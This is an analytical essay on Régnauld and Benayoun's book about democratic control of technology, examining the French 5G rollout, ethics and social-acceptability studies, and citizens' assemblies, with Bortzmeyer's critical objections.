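# "Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part" by Irénée Régnauld and Yaël Benayoun

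## The book and its claim that technical choices escape democratic debate

*Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* ("Technology everywhere, democracy nowhere") is a French essay by Irénée Régnauld and Yaël Benayoun, published by FYP Éditions in September 2020. The subtitle calls it a plea for technological choices to become everyone's business. Régnauld and Benayoun argue that decisions about technology bind the whole population, but hardly anyone gets to discuss them beforehand.

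Irénée Régnauld and Yaël Benayoun co-founded Le Mouton Numérique ("the digital sheep"), a French association that debates the social, political and environmental effects of technology. Régnauld has also run a blog, *Mais où va le web ?* ("Where is the web going?"), since 2014. In the year before the book came out, its topics included moratoria on facial recognition, software that sets employees' working hours, and scandals at food-delivery platforms.

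In his review of *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part*, the French internet engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2020) divides the book into three parts. The first part attacks the rhetoric of progress, the endlessly repeated claim that nobody can oppose technical change. The second examines the usual remedies, such as ethics charters, and finds them inadequate. The last looks for alternatives and closes with five accounts of citizens who deliberated on technical subjects. Régnauld told the magazine Alternatives Économiques (2020) that one of the proposals is a permanent assembly of citizens drawn by lot.

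The book mainly argues against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to it. Few people defend this as a doctrine, but weaker forms of it are very common. Régnauld gives the example of the promise that 5G would bring factories back to France. He answers that relocating industry is a political choice, and that making it depend on a mobile network is determinism.

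The book belongs to *technocritique*, or technocriticism, a current of thought and activism that treats technology as a political matter, open to criticism and refusal. In *La sommation technologique*, Régnauld (2026) calls it a minority current with political influence on the left. He and Benayoun want to replace determinism with technical democracy, in which citizens share in decisions about which technologies a society develops and deploys, and how. *To your machines, citizens!* (Deprez, 2026) reviews a later book by the philosopher Adeline Barbin, who also defends technical democracy against experts' exclusive control. According to the French version of the review (Deprez, 2025), Barbin starts from the view that culture and social interests steer inventions, which in turn act on both. Since technology therefore concerns everyone, she argues, it is a matter for democracy.

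### The argument, step by step

Régnauld and Benayoun's reasoning is close to Barbin's, with an added complaint about how decisions get made in practice. Reconstructed from Régnauld's interview and Bortzmeyer's review, it runs like this:

1. A technology embodies the political and cultural outlook of the people who promote it, and once in place it strengthens that outlook.
2. Choices that shape everyone's life should be open to debate among the people they bind.
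3. In practice, promoters present technological choices as inevitable, and governments and companies make them before anyone has asked what sort of society people want.
4. So technological choices escape democracy, and citizens should get a real say in them.

The claim about outlooks matters because it turns an engineering decision into a political one. Régnauld told Alternatives Économiques that technologies do not arrive by themselves according to laws of evolution, and that their definition and deployment are "the object of power struggles between different political visions" (translated from a Portuguese version of the interview). He added that a technology, once deployed, validates its promoters' vision and even broadens it.

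Mobile standards are a reasonable place to check this. The 2024 bulletin of the Société informatique de France, the French computing society, describes the working groups that write them. Large manufacturers such as Ericsson, Huawei and Qualcomm take a very active part, and Orange is the only French operator with significant activity there. A company gains influence by bringing more engineers and contributions, and by having more patents and research behind it. So there is a struggle, and some companies have far more resources for it than others, but it is less clear that the struggle is between *political visions*. A company that wants its patents in the standard may simply want to sell equipment, with no view about the good society. The weaker claim, that a technology reflects the interests of whoever had the power to shape it, seems well supported and is probably enough for the argument.

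The principle that people should be able to debate what binds them becomes contentious once one asks what counts as debate. An elected government decided to deploy 5G in France, and a public regulator ran the auction, so a defender of the decision could say that the process was democratic. Régnauld replies that the state imposed the choice from above, without consulting local elected officials or citizens. The disagreement is over whether a general election every few years gives enough consent for such a decision. Anyone who thinks it does can accept the rest of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

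Régnauld and Benayoun's complaint about practice contains two separate charges. The first is that promoters of a technology say there is no choice, and the second is that the decision comes before the discussion. A government could be guilty of either without the other, but Régnauld and Benayoun found plenty of both in the 5G affair.

### 5G in France, 2018–2020

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, issued its framework for 5G in 2015, and an international partnership of standards bodies then worked out the specifications. The French government published its deployment roadmap on 16 July 2018. According to the sociologists Demortain and Féron (2020), in *Les risques du déploiement*, the authorities began planning the frequency auction and launching pilot projects that autumn. Officials presented 5G as a technological leap that France must not miss. Demortain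 and Féron found no sign that 5G was controversial in France in 2018; local opposition to antennas appeared only in 2019. The telecoms regulator opened the procedure for awarding the main frequency band in December 2019 and accepted four candidate operators in March 2020 (Arcep, 2021).

Only then did a body of ordinary citizens take up the question at national level. The Citizens' Convention for the Climate brought together 150 people drawn by lot to find ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. According to *La 5G coûte que coûte, au mépris de la démocratie ?*, a written question to the prime minister from the opposition MP François Ruffin, 98% of the members backed a moratorium on 5G in June 2020 until there were results on its effects on health and climate. Ruffin wrote that they saw no real use in moving from 4G to 5G and that, in line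 with the book's complaint about the order of decisions, they wanted the state to weigh 5G against fibre "before and not after" (translated) it granted the licences.

On 29 June President Emmanuel Macron promised to take up all of the Convention's proposals except three, which he called his "jokers", and the moratorium was not among those three. The ministers for ecology and health then wrote to the prime minister asking him to wait for the national health agency's assessment, due in early 2021. Even Martin Bouygues, whose group was one of the bidders, wanted the award delayed by a few months and thought that avoiding the public debate would be a serious mistake.

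In September the mayors of several large cities called for a moratorium too. Macron replied that he did not believe the "Amish model" could solve today's ecological problems, and he accused opponents of wanting to go back to the oil lamp. The government kept the auction date of 29 September. Arcep issued the licences on 12 November, and the operators launched their first 5G offers before the end of the year. Ruffin's question about whether the government intended to respect its own Convention lapsed unanswered when the parliamentary term ended in 2022.

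Ruffin was an opponent, but the dates do not depend on his politics. The state had already approved four bidders when the Convention asked for an assessment before any licences were issued. The networks were already running when the health agency published its report in April 2021 and a revised version in February 2022. The agency found new health risks unlikely, which does not weaken the book's case, since by Bortzmeyer's account Régnauld and Benayoun had already set the health argument aside. The regulator, Arcep, later moved closer to the critics' position. Its study *Choisir son numérique* (2025), based on fifteen interviews with companies, academics and local authorities, suggests that a perceived lack of democratic debate may help explain the dispute. It also argues that small expert circles settle the main technical and economic choices at world level, so local consultation at the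 deployment stage comes too late to rethink them. If that is right, the French auction came late in the process, and a moratorium would have delayed 5G without changing those choices.

Régnauld's interview, given a week before the auction, is mostly about the arguments that made the outcome look settled. One is France's eternal "lateness" compared with its foreign competitors, which he calls a trap because it leaves people feeling cornered. It is also an odd argument for a determinist, since, as Bortzmeyer points out in his review, a country that has fallen behind must have managed to slow progress down. Being late may have real costs, to exporters for instance, but people need to name those costs and debate whether they outweigh the benefits of waiting.

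Promoters also argued that France needed 5G because mobile data traffic was forecast to keep growing. Régnauld called such predictions close to self-fulfilling prophecies, because operators build capacity for the traffic they expect and that capacity then attracts the traffic. Later evidence partly supports him. Most of the experts Arcep interviewed, including people in the industry, thought that what companies offer shapes digital habits more than users' prior wants do. The regulator also accepts that its own push to extend 4G everywhere amplified the growth in mobile use. The prophecy looks weaker for 5G. Average consumption rose from 0.5 gigabytes a month per user in 2014 to 15 in 2023, yet in 2023 only about one SIM card in six was active on a 5G network. Those cards may well belong to the heaviest users, but 5G is unlikely to have produced most of the traffic used to justify it. Growth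 also slowed, from around 90% a year after the arrival of 4G to around 25% a year up to 2023, with a further slowdown expected for 2024. Traffic did keep growing, as the promoters predicted, but nobody can observe what would have happened if France had not built the network. Régnauld complained at the time that asking about this was "the forbidden question" (translated).

He thought the question useful because it leads to the subject of limits, which societies have already set on technology by banning anti-personnel mines and restricting cloning. He said that 5G is not in the same class, and that he meant only that refusing a technology is a normal political act.

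Régnauld distinguishes two kinds of progress. Technical progress improves something that already exists, as in the step from 4G to 5G, while social progress is far broader. People once assumed that the first brought the second, and he thinks the link is no longer clear. People arguing for 5G conflated the two, reasoning that a faster network is progress and that only someone nostalgic for oil lamps could object. France has to divide its carbon emissions by six by 2050, and Régnauld would have asked whether 5G helps with that, and how. He did not claim to know the answer, and he accepted that digital tools do some good, as with car-sharing, though such savings can lead people to consume more elsewhere. He objected to deploying 5G before finding out.

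### Supermarket tills

Benayoun has since given a more everyday example, the spread of self-checkouts in French supermarkets from 2018. She discussed it at a round table held by La Fonda, a French think tank on voluntary associations, as recorded in *Numérisation de la société* by Benayoun, Comblez and Marti. The business press covered the spread widely, and self-checkouts were presented as an unstoppable technology that would also spare cashiers a tiring job. Benayoun said that the machines already existed, and that supermarket chains, which compete fiercely, rolled them out in response to Amazon's launch of a shop without staff. She added that the job stayed tiring or got worse, because attendants now stand all day watching six machines and customers no longer say hello to them.

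Benayoun offered no documents for the motive she attributed to the chains, so it is best treated as a plausible reading. But self-checkouts illustrate her point in a way 5G cannot, because almost everybody has used one and the gap between the official reason for them (kindness to cashiers) and the likely one (fear of Amazon) is easy to see. She asks who decides the norms of use, and answers that manufacturers mostly do, according to the state of the market, and that citizens become involved only once the service is already running.

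The self-checkout example also raises a difficulty. The state allocates 5G frequencies, so there was a public decision to contest, but no minister licensed self-checkouts. If citizens should have a say there too, the argument extends to the ordinary investment decisions of private companies, and "open to debate" has to mean much more than consulting people before an auction. Benayoun's other example at the same event fits the argument more easily. In Seine-Saint-Denis, north of Paris, the state moved appointments for renewing residence permits online and released only a hundred a month. People have to take screenshots to prove that they tried to book one. Here a public authority is restricting access to a right, and the booking website makes the restriction look like a technical matter.

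### Bortzmeyer's objections

Bortzmeyer is a useful critic because he shares most of the book's premises. Seven months before it came out, Bortzmeyer (2020) wrote in *À propos du débat sur la 5G* that deploying 5G was a political choice, that no physical or social law made it inevitable, and that the underlying question was who decides, and in whose interest. He most liked the book's attack on the rhetoric of progress, but he objects to how the book handles its thesis.

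Bortzmeyer thinks Régnauld and Benayoun sometimes slip into the determinism they denounce. They write that a technology *will have* certain consequences, as if it acted on its own. He sees a messier relation, in which a society makes a technology and then uses it in a certain way. Cars spread because people made decisions in their favour, such as tearing up railway lines. Writing as though the car spread by itself absolves those people of responsibility and so leaves out the politics.

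This objection applies to half of what Régnauld says in the interview. He and Bortzmeyer agree almost word for word on where technologies come from, but Bortzmeyer distrusts sentences like the one about a deployed technology widening its promoters' horizon. That sentence can be defended by naming the people involved. Once operators have paid for a 5G network, they have every reason to push the services that will fill it, and opponents have to contest a network that already exists. The claim is then about money already spent and positions already taken, not about a machine acting on its own. Bortzmeyer himself grants that technologies have some logic of their own (nobody will run a nuclear power station as a small local cooperative), so the two differ less over substance than over how loosely one may talk. Loose talk still matters, because a reader who thinks that 5G *causes* the all-digital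 society has no more reason to look for the decision-makers than one who thinks progress causes it.

Bortzmeyer also objects that the book groups very different struggles together. He argues that Amazon warehouse workers who protest about their conditions are fighting exploitation, whether or not people call their employer a "tech" company. Uber drivers want to be recognized as employees, while opponents of Linky, the smart electricity meter that the grid operator Enedis installed across France, have different aims. Even the Luddites, he says, were fighting unemployment and poverty more than machines.

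The grouping is deliberate. In February 2020, a post on Régnauld's blog opened with the complaint that taking digital controversies one by one keeps an issue out of sight. There is evidence for some of the pairings. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Avis aux opposants à la 5G* describes the campaign against 5G as using reflexes and working methods learned in the fight against Linky meters, and Demortain and Féron likewise place the meters and 5G in one long French dispute over electromagnetic waves. Benayoun's example of supermarket attendants shows how a decision about equipment can also be a decision about working conditions. This is a fair answer on the warehouses, at least where machines set the pace or posture of the work. Bortzmeyer seems to be right about the Uber drivers. Their demand concerns a legal status, which a court or a parliament could grant without changing the app. All these people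 are contesting power, but that is true of most political conflicts and does not make them allies in a dispute about technology.

Bortzmeyer's sharpest disagreement with the book is over 5G. He says Régnauld and Benayoun adopt the idea that 5G is a major subject that commits the whole of society, without seriously examining the arguments. He expanded on this a few days after the review, in *La question de la 5G mérite-t-elle autant de passions ?* (Bortzmeyer, 2020). 5G is a way of getting onto the network, he wrote, and people will use it for the same things as before, such as watching Netflix or reading Wikipedia. He added that Facebook collects as much data over 4G, and that surveillance cameras, connected objects and the environmental damage were all there before 5G. In his view, the idea of a revolution came from the sales departments, and the critics, oddly, accepted it without question.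 Meanwhile, hardly anyone discussed "network slicing", a feature that really was new, which lets an operator run several virtual networks over one physical connection. This could make it easier to sell a bare minimum to some customers and a better internet to others.

Later evidence has supported this objection. Parliament's technology assessment office had already found that 5G was not a large technological leap. Arcep concluded in 2025 that 5G had not matched the success of 4G, and that its main benefit for the general public so far was extra capacity. By the third quarter of 2024, only 26% of SIM cards were active on 5G networks, even after some operators had opened those networks to all their customers for the Paris Olympics.

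Either 5G transforms society, in which case Régnauld and Benayoun have accepted the promoters' advertising, or it is a modest upgrade and a poor example of a choice that shapes everyone's life. Régnauld's interview suggests a way out. He said that in the long run 5G represents the fully digital society, and that it *became* a social question because people wanted to put technology back into the political arena, after Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance and years of public services moving online. This plausibly explains why the row broke out, but it changes the argument to the claim that a technology deserves debate when enough people contest it, whatever it actually does. Public attention is a bad guide to importance. Bortzmeyer's own candidates for debate were the French state's agreements with Microsoft for its schools, health services and armed forces. Nobody outside a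 handful of free-software activists argued about these agreements, yet they shape how the state works, which makes them a better example than 5G on the book's own premises.

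## Ethics and social acceptability as substitutes for a decision

When a technology makes people uneasy, its promoters seldom offer to drop it. They are more likely to publish an ethics charter, or to find out what the public will tolerate and adjust the launch. According to Bortzmeyer, Régnauld and Benayoun criticize, among other things, the demand for "ethical tech".

### The advertising panels

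Bortzmeyer finds the word "ethical" too vague to rule anyone out. All companies claim to be ethical, he writes, even those with the vilest practices, and they have charters and seminars to support the claim. His review mixes his own opinions with the book's, but he and the book both seem to hold that ethical discussion often works as a smokescreen, because people argue endlessly about one detail of a project as though the rest raised no problem.

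Régnauld and Benayoun give the example of advertising panels that collect personal data from people walking past. The panels provoked a debate over whether the tracking was ethical and complied with data-protection law. If the privacy campaigners had won outright, the owner would have removed the sensors and kept the panels, without anyone having discussed whether the panels were a good idea. They would still have used electricity and caught the eye of passers-by who had not asked for them.

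It is less clear that the privacy debate prevented a debate on the underlying question. Bortzmeyer writes that it served to dodge that question, but he gives no evidence that anyone intended this. A more mundane explanation is that someone worried about personal data can point to a law and complain to a regulator, while someone who thinks the panel wastes electricity has no obvious place to go. If so, privacy campaigners are not at fault, and the remedy is to create a place to debate the underlying question.

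The questions this example raises also have no natural stopping point. Bortzmeyer goes on from the panels to the usefulness of advertising in general, and somebody else could go on to capitalism. One practical answer is to stop at the decision somebody is about to make. If a city is about to sign a contract for panels, a debate that cannot end in rejecting them leaves out the question of whether to install them.

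Ethics committees often fail this test, at least according to *L'art de faire avaler la pilule* ("The art of getting people to swallow the pill"), an inquiry by Kent and Lane (pseudonyms taken from Superman) published around 2009 in the first issue of the French magazine *Revue Z*. They say that developers neglect the committees' recommendations, which lead at most to warnings and leaflets. They also describe a 2006 parliamentary hearing on the ethics of biometrics. After 86 pages of testimony, some of it from opponents, the chairman concluded that biometrics "exists and will exist" (translated) and that fighting it would be a rearguard action. If he thought so beforehand, no testimony could have changed his conclusion.

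Kent and Lane also quote Renzo Tomellini, who ran the European Commission's nanoscience unit. He told the French Senate that his approach was utilitarian, not moral. Investors wanted to avoid upsets like the one over genetically modified organisms (GMOs), he said, and attention to ethics gave them security. This doesn't discredit the ethics, since people can do the right thing for commercial reasons. But it suggests that investors will pay for answers that make a project safer to fund, and have much less reason to pay someone to ask whether the project should exist.

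### The trolley problem in a driverless car

In the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy, a runaway tram will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards a smaller number. In the driverless version, a car is a fraction of a second from a crash and cannot spare everyone, and the question is whose life it should put at risk.

Bortzmeyer regards this as another distraction and complains that Régnauld and Benayoun give it far more attention than it deserves. Human drivers hardly ever have enough reliable information to weigh lives in the moment before an accident. A car may have more, and can calculate quickly and without panic, but he doubts that it would often face a dilemma so simple and clearly defined. The solemn discussion also draws attention away from the problems of using cars at all.

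He is probably right about the neat version, but he does not consider a more ordinary one. Whoever writes the software has to choose how much room to leave a cyclist, and how hard to brake for something that may only be a plastic bag. These choices are a real ethical matter because they distribute risk among people on every trip, and engineers will make them whether or not anyone else takes part. The criticism of ethics talk still holds, though, because a society could get every setting right without ever asking whether it wants driverless cars, or fewer cars of any kind. As for the complaint about proportion, the book could hardly criticise this distraction without describing it.

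### Acceptance, acceptability and consent

Ethics is about whether a project is right, and social acceptability is about whether people will stand for it. People accept a technology when they use it, or at least don't stop it. Acceptability is the acceptance that promoters expect and often try to produce. Consent is more demanding, because it counts only if the people concerned could have refused. The residents of Seine-Saint-Denis who book their permit appointments online accept the website, but nobody could say they consented to it. Marie-Ève Maillé and Pierre Batellier used the standard of consent as the title of their 2017 book on social acceptability, *Sans oui, c'est non !* ("Without a yes, it's a no").

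Neither Bortzmeyer's review nor Régnauld's 2020 interview contains the term "acceptability". Régnauld came closest to the subject in Alternatives Économiques, where he complained that "the means come before the ends" (translated from the Portuguese version). This amounts to an objection to acceptability studies, since anyone researching how to get a technology accepted has already taken the end for granted. But other writers developed the objection using the term "acceptability".

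According to Deprez, Adeline Barbin grants that public consultation includes the views of citizens and local committees, but argues that its purpose is still to make innovations acceptable. Her example is food labelling. The European Union requires manufacturers to label GMOs so that shoppers can choose whether to buy them, but this gives nobody an occasion to consider whether GMOs are a good idea or to refuse the crop itself. A research volume from Éditions EMS (2023) makes much the same distinction between getting an innovation accepted and opening it to debate.

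### From oil spills to focus groups

The notion of social acceptability seems to have reached France by two routes. *Participation et construction de l'acceptabilité sociale* (Noury and Seguin, 2021) traces one to industrial disasters. Scientists and ecologists began to question large projects in the 1960s, before the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967, the toxic cloud at Seveso in 1976, and the disasters at Bhopal in 1984 and Chernobyl in 1986. Citizens then organised against new projects, and promoters looked for ways to head off opposition. They mostly assumed that people would accept a project if someone explained it properly.

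Kent and Lane trace the other origin to product research. In the 1980s the American researcher Fred Davis modelled why people adopt a technology, with perceived usefulness and ease of use as the main variables. In 1999 the sociologist Philippe Mallein founded a company in Grenoble to study how consumers would receive innovations. By his own count he sold his method to more than 150 clients, including France Telecom and Bouygues. The difference in origins matters because residents cannot refuse a nuclear plant the way customers can refuse a telephone, so a method designed for customers is of little help in deciding what residents are owed.

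The best evidence that some of this work became manipulative comes from inside France Telecom. Magali Bicaïs, a sociologist who spent several years in one of its laboratories for her doctorate, told Kent and Lane that the studies no longer examined what people needed or wanted, only what they would not tolerate. She cited an internal research report of December 2004 on location tracking and video calls, which said the operator could use time either to let trust develop or to manipulate users into accepting later "what is unacceptable now" (translated). The report does not show that France Telecom chose manipulation, and its bluntness may even have been a warning, but it did present manipulation as an option.

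The focus groups worked in the same spirit. Researchers showed a concept to about fifteen people. According to Bicaïs, they dealt with negative reactions early and then discussed only advantages, and participants never had a share in any decision. A former researcher whom Kent and Lane call Lucien described listing the "brakes" on a product, such as mobile phones for children under six, and then the levers that would release them. The resulting concessions closely resemble the advertising panel without its sensors. For example, if fingerprinting children at the canteen door seems too much like police work, the supplier scans the outline of the hand instead.

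Kent and Lane are openly hostile and rely heavily on two insiders, so their account may not hold for the whole profession. Sylvie Tarozzi, who worked in France Telecom's acceptability department, told them that her job was to take users into account, not to get technologies accepted. Such work can do both. A study that finds people hate a feature may lead to a better product, which benefits users, but it doesn't give them a way to turn the product down.

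Public research drew social scientists into similar work. *Les corps ne mentent pas* (2012) describes how European programmes first asked them to judge technology policy from outside, then invited them into the projects themselves, mainly to work on the social acceptability of technological choices.

### Two water projects

Noury and Seguin share the embarrassment that many social scientists feel about this role. They find that some participatory strategies are closer to manipulation than to a wish to build a solution together. In these, organisers restrict discussion to one solution and its adjustments, leaving out the original problem and the reasons for choosing that solution. In 2009, the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), the French public body that organises debates on large projects, held one on nanotechnologies. Activists including Pièces et main d'œuvre disrupted it because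 they saw it as an exercise in getting the technology accepted.

Noury and Seguin then describe two projects that began this way and changed course. The first was about reusing treated wastewater in the Luberon, a drought-prone part of Provence. In 2016 the regional water agency called for projects to make up France's "lateness" in the field (the same argument Régnauld objects to over 5G). Researchers set up an experimental plot and studied the idea's acceptability. Most people had never heard of it and had no instinctive objection, but they asked about health risks. A website and a public meeting attracted almost nobody.

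So the team began presenting the drought instead of the solution. At local events, they ran a game in which mayors and farmers share a river that is running low, with wastewater reuse as one possible response. Players argued mostly about whether to increase the water supply or use less water, a question the original project had not left open.

The second project was in Brie, east of Paris, where in 2010 researchers proposed artificial wetlands to filter pollutants out of farm drainage. They had picked thirteen sites before they talked to the farmers, who worried about losing productive land, upkeep, invasive species and having the pollution made visible. From 2017, a new project took the pollution itself as its starting point. It brought in elected officials, anglers, hunters and environmental groups, and over a year the participants also considered changes in farming practices.

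Both cases suggest that a discussion that starts from a problem allows answers that a discussion of a ready-made solution excludes. They are weaker evidence that participants gained any power, because it is easy to let people reject a project that nobody is about to build. Noury and Seguin report no final decision in either place, and they say that wastewater reuse in the Luberon was still very hypothetical.

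### The case for studying acceptability

In March 2026 the French Academy of Technologies published *L'acceptabilité sociale des projets politiques, technologiques et d'infrastructures*, a long defence of the concept of social acceptability by Gendron, Joly and colleagues. They concede that the term makes people uncomfortable, because many take it to mean strategies for getting things accepted. They instead use it to mean the social process by which a population comes to welcome or reject a project. They studied eleven cases over more than two years and borrow a scale that runs from rejection through tolerance and support to co-ownership.

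Régnauld and Benayoun would agree with much of what the group found. Opponents are not irrational, and they usually disagree about values or think that the costs and benefits are unfairly shared. Expertise seldom calms a dispute, and participation can feed one when people see it as a manoeuvre to contain them. The group also notes that a lack of opposition does not prove consent, because opponents may lack the means to organise or may face a fait accompli. It also asks who defined the problem. In *L'épreuve d'acceptabilité sociale, ou la composition disputée du collectif*, Barbier makes the compatible proposal that the burden of making a project acceptable should not rest only on a public seen as stubborn and in need of educating and convincing.

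This is a serious answer to the charge that acceptability is only marketing. Gendron and colleagues also have a good reason to keep studying the subject, since dealing with the ecological crisis will require changes that people have to accept. But understanding why people refuse a project does not give them the right to refuse it. A developer could use the report to choose a site where fewer people would object.

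In *Nucléaire et renouvelables* (2023), Chantal Jouanno, a former minister who chaired the CNDP, argues that public debate is a way to identify the conditions under which a project is feasible, not a tool for acceptability. She says it has to happen early, while several options are open and there is no finished project whose acceptability anyone could measure. It should bring out disagreements rather than aim at consensus. She insists that the options include a "zero scenario" (translated), in which the project does not go ahead.

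"No" is formally a possible outcome, but the record is mixed. Jouanno writes that 60% of the CNDP's public debates changed the project profoundly, and she cites an offshore wind farm near Oléron that the ministry moved out of a marine park after a debate in 2022. These are real changes, but the wind farm was moved rather than refused, and she gives no figure for projects that were dropped. She also lists nuclear debates in which people felt, often correctly, that the decision had already been made. At Flamanville in 2005, the chairman of the debate complained that politicians kept announcing that the reactor would go ahead. Her first condition for a useful debate is a decision-maker who is sincerely prepared to change course, so the public's power to refuse a project depends on the decision-maker's goodwill.

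In the introduction to his 2026 book, Régnauld faces the same problem in reverse, asking how to think about the "social acceptability" of disengaging from some technologies when they may be indispensable to daily life. He has reason to worry, since he notes that the French are among the world's most active users of generative AI. Someone who wants to withdraw a service that people rely on is also a promoter, and can just as easily start looking for ways to get the plan through. Régnauld wants democratic control over technology to reduce "what must be reduced" (translated) and to give the rest purposes that people have openly deliberated. The word "must" is awkward, because the people who depend on a technology would also need to be able to refuse its removal.

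## Citizens' assemblies and other ways to decide on technology

Régnauld and Benayoun devote the last part of their book to how people could refuse a technology, and on what grounds. Bortzmeyer finds this part the most interesting and also the trickiest, because many people laugh at start-up jargon but far fewer agree on what to do instead. He says Régnauld and Benayoun first try to restore some confidence by reminding readers that people have changed the world before. He likes their example of France setting up its social security system when the war had just ruined the country.

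Régnauld and Benayoun want people to debate each technology on its merits, so that someone can accept one, hesitate over another and turn down a third. They suggest judging whether a technology will favour authoritarian tendencies or democracy. They also propose a permanent assembly drawn by lot, which Régnauld told Alternatives Économiques would have real powers.

"Authoritarian" and "democratic" are loose terms, and Bortzmeyer doesn't say how the book applies them. Adeline Barbin has a fuller version of the test. According to Deprez, she counts a technique as democratic to the extent that people can actively help decide which values go into it. She also considers whether it makes people more dependent or protects their autonomy. Sterile GMO seeds make farmers more dependent because they have to buy new seeds every year. The website for residence-permit appointments in Seine-Saint-Denis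 is harder to classify, because it shuts people out when there are too few appointments but would be convenient if there were enough. So the test seems to work better on a particular deployment, with a known operator and known terms, than on a technology in general.

### How the debates work

Régnauld said in the interview that France already has institutions for debating technical subjects, such as the CNDP, and that the available formats include hybrid forums, public debates and citizens' conventions. These formats differ a good deal in who gets to speak and in what happens afterwards.

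In a citizens' convention, a public authority puts a question to a group of people drawn by lot. Political scientists call such groups "mini-publics". Denmark has long used small ones, called consensus conferences, to consider contested technologies. *Démocratie délibérative et transition écologique* (2024) lists mini-publics as one of four kinds of democratic innovation, alongside local assemblies and participatory budgets, referendums and popular initiatives, and electronic democracy.

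The Climate Convention followed these steps on a large scale. Its organisers balanced the draw by sex, age, education, occupation, type of area and region. The members met over seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 (Courant, 2021, *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*). They heard experts, worked out proposals and voted on them, approving 149 measures. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, by researchers who watched the debates, reports that technical and legal experts contributed heavily and that the steering board was in constant contact with the members. It also describes a strong push for consensus, which left little room for dissent.

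A convention's proposals have no legal force, so their effect depends on what the authority has promised to do with them. Macron had promised to pass on the national climate convention's proposals "without filter" (translated), to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The council of the Grenoble metropolitan area promised less when it set up its own climate convention in January 2021. According to the CNDP (2024), which the council asked to support the process and its independence, the council invited its 49 municipalities to take part and decided to put the proposals before its own elected members.

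A CNDP debate is open to anyone, and nobody votes. A company or public body planning a large enough project has to notify the Commission, which decides whether to hold a debate and appoints a team to run it. The developer publishes a file on the project. For up to four months, or six if the Commission extends the debate, residents, associations, experts and elected officials can question the developer at public meetings or send written contributions. Within two months of the end, the organisers publish an account of the arguments, but they don't say whether the project should go ahead. By law, the developer then has three months to announce whether it will continue, and with what changes, if any.

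This format serves people who want to stop a project less well than people who want to improve it. Mabi (2017), a communication researcher who has studied CNDP debates, argues that digital tools sometimes help keep the most radical criticism at a distance so that a debate can take place. That may be the only way to hold a meeting that activists would otherwise disrupt, but the record of the debate will then understate the opposition.

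"Hybrid forum" is a term from the sociology of science for disputes in which experts, politicians, companies and lay citizens examine a technical question together. These forums have no fixed procedure. Typically, people affected by a project raise something the specialists left out, other groups add their own knowledge, and the participants end up redefining the problem. The later discussions about farm pollution in Brie come close to this. There is usually no vote and no official recipient for the result, so a hybrid forum matters only if the participants act differently afterwards.

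Régnauld thinks these formats raise the level of debate and tend to limit drift into conspiracy theories. He offers no evidence for this in the interview, though it is plausible that people behave better when they have to answer an engineer in the same room. The book closes with five accounts of citizen participation, which should be the best evidence. Bortzmeyer calls them interesting and takes them as a sign that the future isn't settled in advance, but he doesn't name them, and Régnauld doesn't describe them in the interview. Five examples picked by advocates could show that lay people can handle a technical question, but not how often anyone in power acts on their answer.

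### The case against a referendum on 5G

By September 2020, some opponents of 5G wanted a referendum. Régnauld told Alternatives Économiques that a referendum was a poor tool for this decision because it forces a binary answer to a complex subject. He said 5G could be deployed in several ways and there was still time to discuss them. He had some sympathy for the people asking for a vote, who he thought were desperate and had no other option left. Escoubès and Proriol (2021), in *Democracy, differently*, make the same objection to the Brexit referendum, where voters had to choose between Leave and Remain without knowing what form either would take.

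A referendum could have decided on the Climate Convention's request for a moratorium on 5G, because whether to wait for an assessment is a yes-or-no question. The objection does hold for decisions about how to deploy 5G. A country could build it only where 4G is saturated, make the licences depend on energy use, or forbid operators to sell better internet service to some customers than to others. A yes-or-no vote on "5G" would not settle which of these rules to adopt.

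A referendum would also have produced a result that the government would have found very hard to ignore, which the Convention did not. Citizens' assemblies and referendums can work together, as they did in Ireland, where an assembly discussed abortion at length and made recommendations before voters changed the constitution in a 2018 referendum. Régnauld's argument is a good reason not to start with a referendum, but a weaker reason never to hold one after citizens have worked out the options.

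### Nobody foresaw Facebook

Bortzmeyer doubts that debating a technology in advance can show whether it will favour democracy. He writes that a technology's consequences often surprise even its creators and change over time. He thinks it far from certain that people debating the internet before its deployment would have predicted what followed, since the internet of the 1980s did not already contain an early form of today's Facebook.

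He is surely right about prediction, but the problem applies to everybody, including the operator that invests in 5G and the minister who approves it. If all of them are guessing, it is hard to see why the decision should belong to the people who stand to profit from one answer. The objection is stronger against early refusals. An assembly that turned down public computer networks in 1985 might have spared its country Facebook but also deprived it of Wikipedia, without its members ever learning about either.

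A better answer to Bortzmeyer is that an assembly can decide without forecasting much, provided it can change its mind. It could approve a trial in one region, or a licence for five years, and then look at what had happened. This is probably the best argument for making the assembly *permanent*, which a one-off convention can't match however well it deliberates. Many smaller decisions about advertising, personal data and takeovers came between the internet of the 1980s and today's Facebook, and a standing body could have taken those up as they arose. (A French assembly would still have had limited hold over an American company.)

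It remains hard to choose when to debate a technology. The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what needs changing, and by the time its effects are clear, too much money and too many habits depend on it to change it easily. Régnauld accepts that debate takes time and isn't always compatible with the pace of innovation. A five-year licence would help only if the assembly could really refuse to renew it. Operators would then ask for compensation or invest less, though that would sometimes be worth accepting.

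### What citizens need to know

Bortzmeyer also objects that the book doesn't require people to learn something about a technical question before deciding it, a requirement he considers very important. He doesn't want to leave decisions to professionals, which he says would be technocracy, but it bothers him that an election gives the same vote to somebody who has studied a subject and to somebody who hasn't even watched a YouTube video about it. He cites a poll that asked the French whether chloroquine worked against Covid-19, which he thought absurd, less because the respondents weren't doctors than because nobody knew what effort they had made to find out. He saw nonsense from both camps on 5G, and he thinks professional politicians are often just as ignorant.

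Bortzmeyer's objection applies more to referendums and opinion polls than to citizens' conventions, since, as he notes himself, people drawn by lot have the chance to learn about the subject. The book therefore contains an answer to his objection, although Régnauld and Benayoun don't present it as one.

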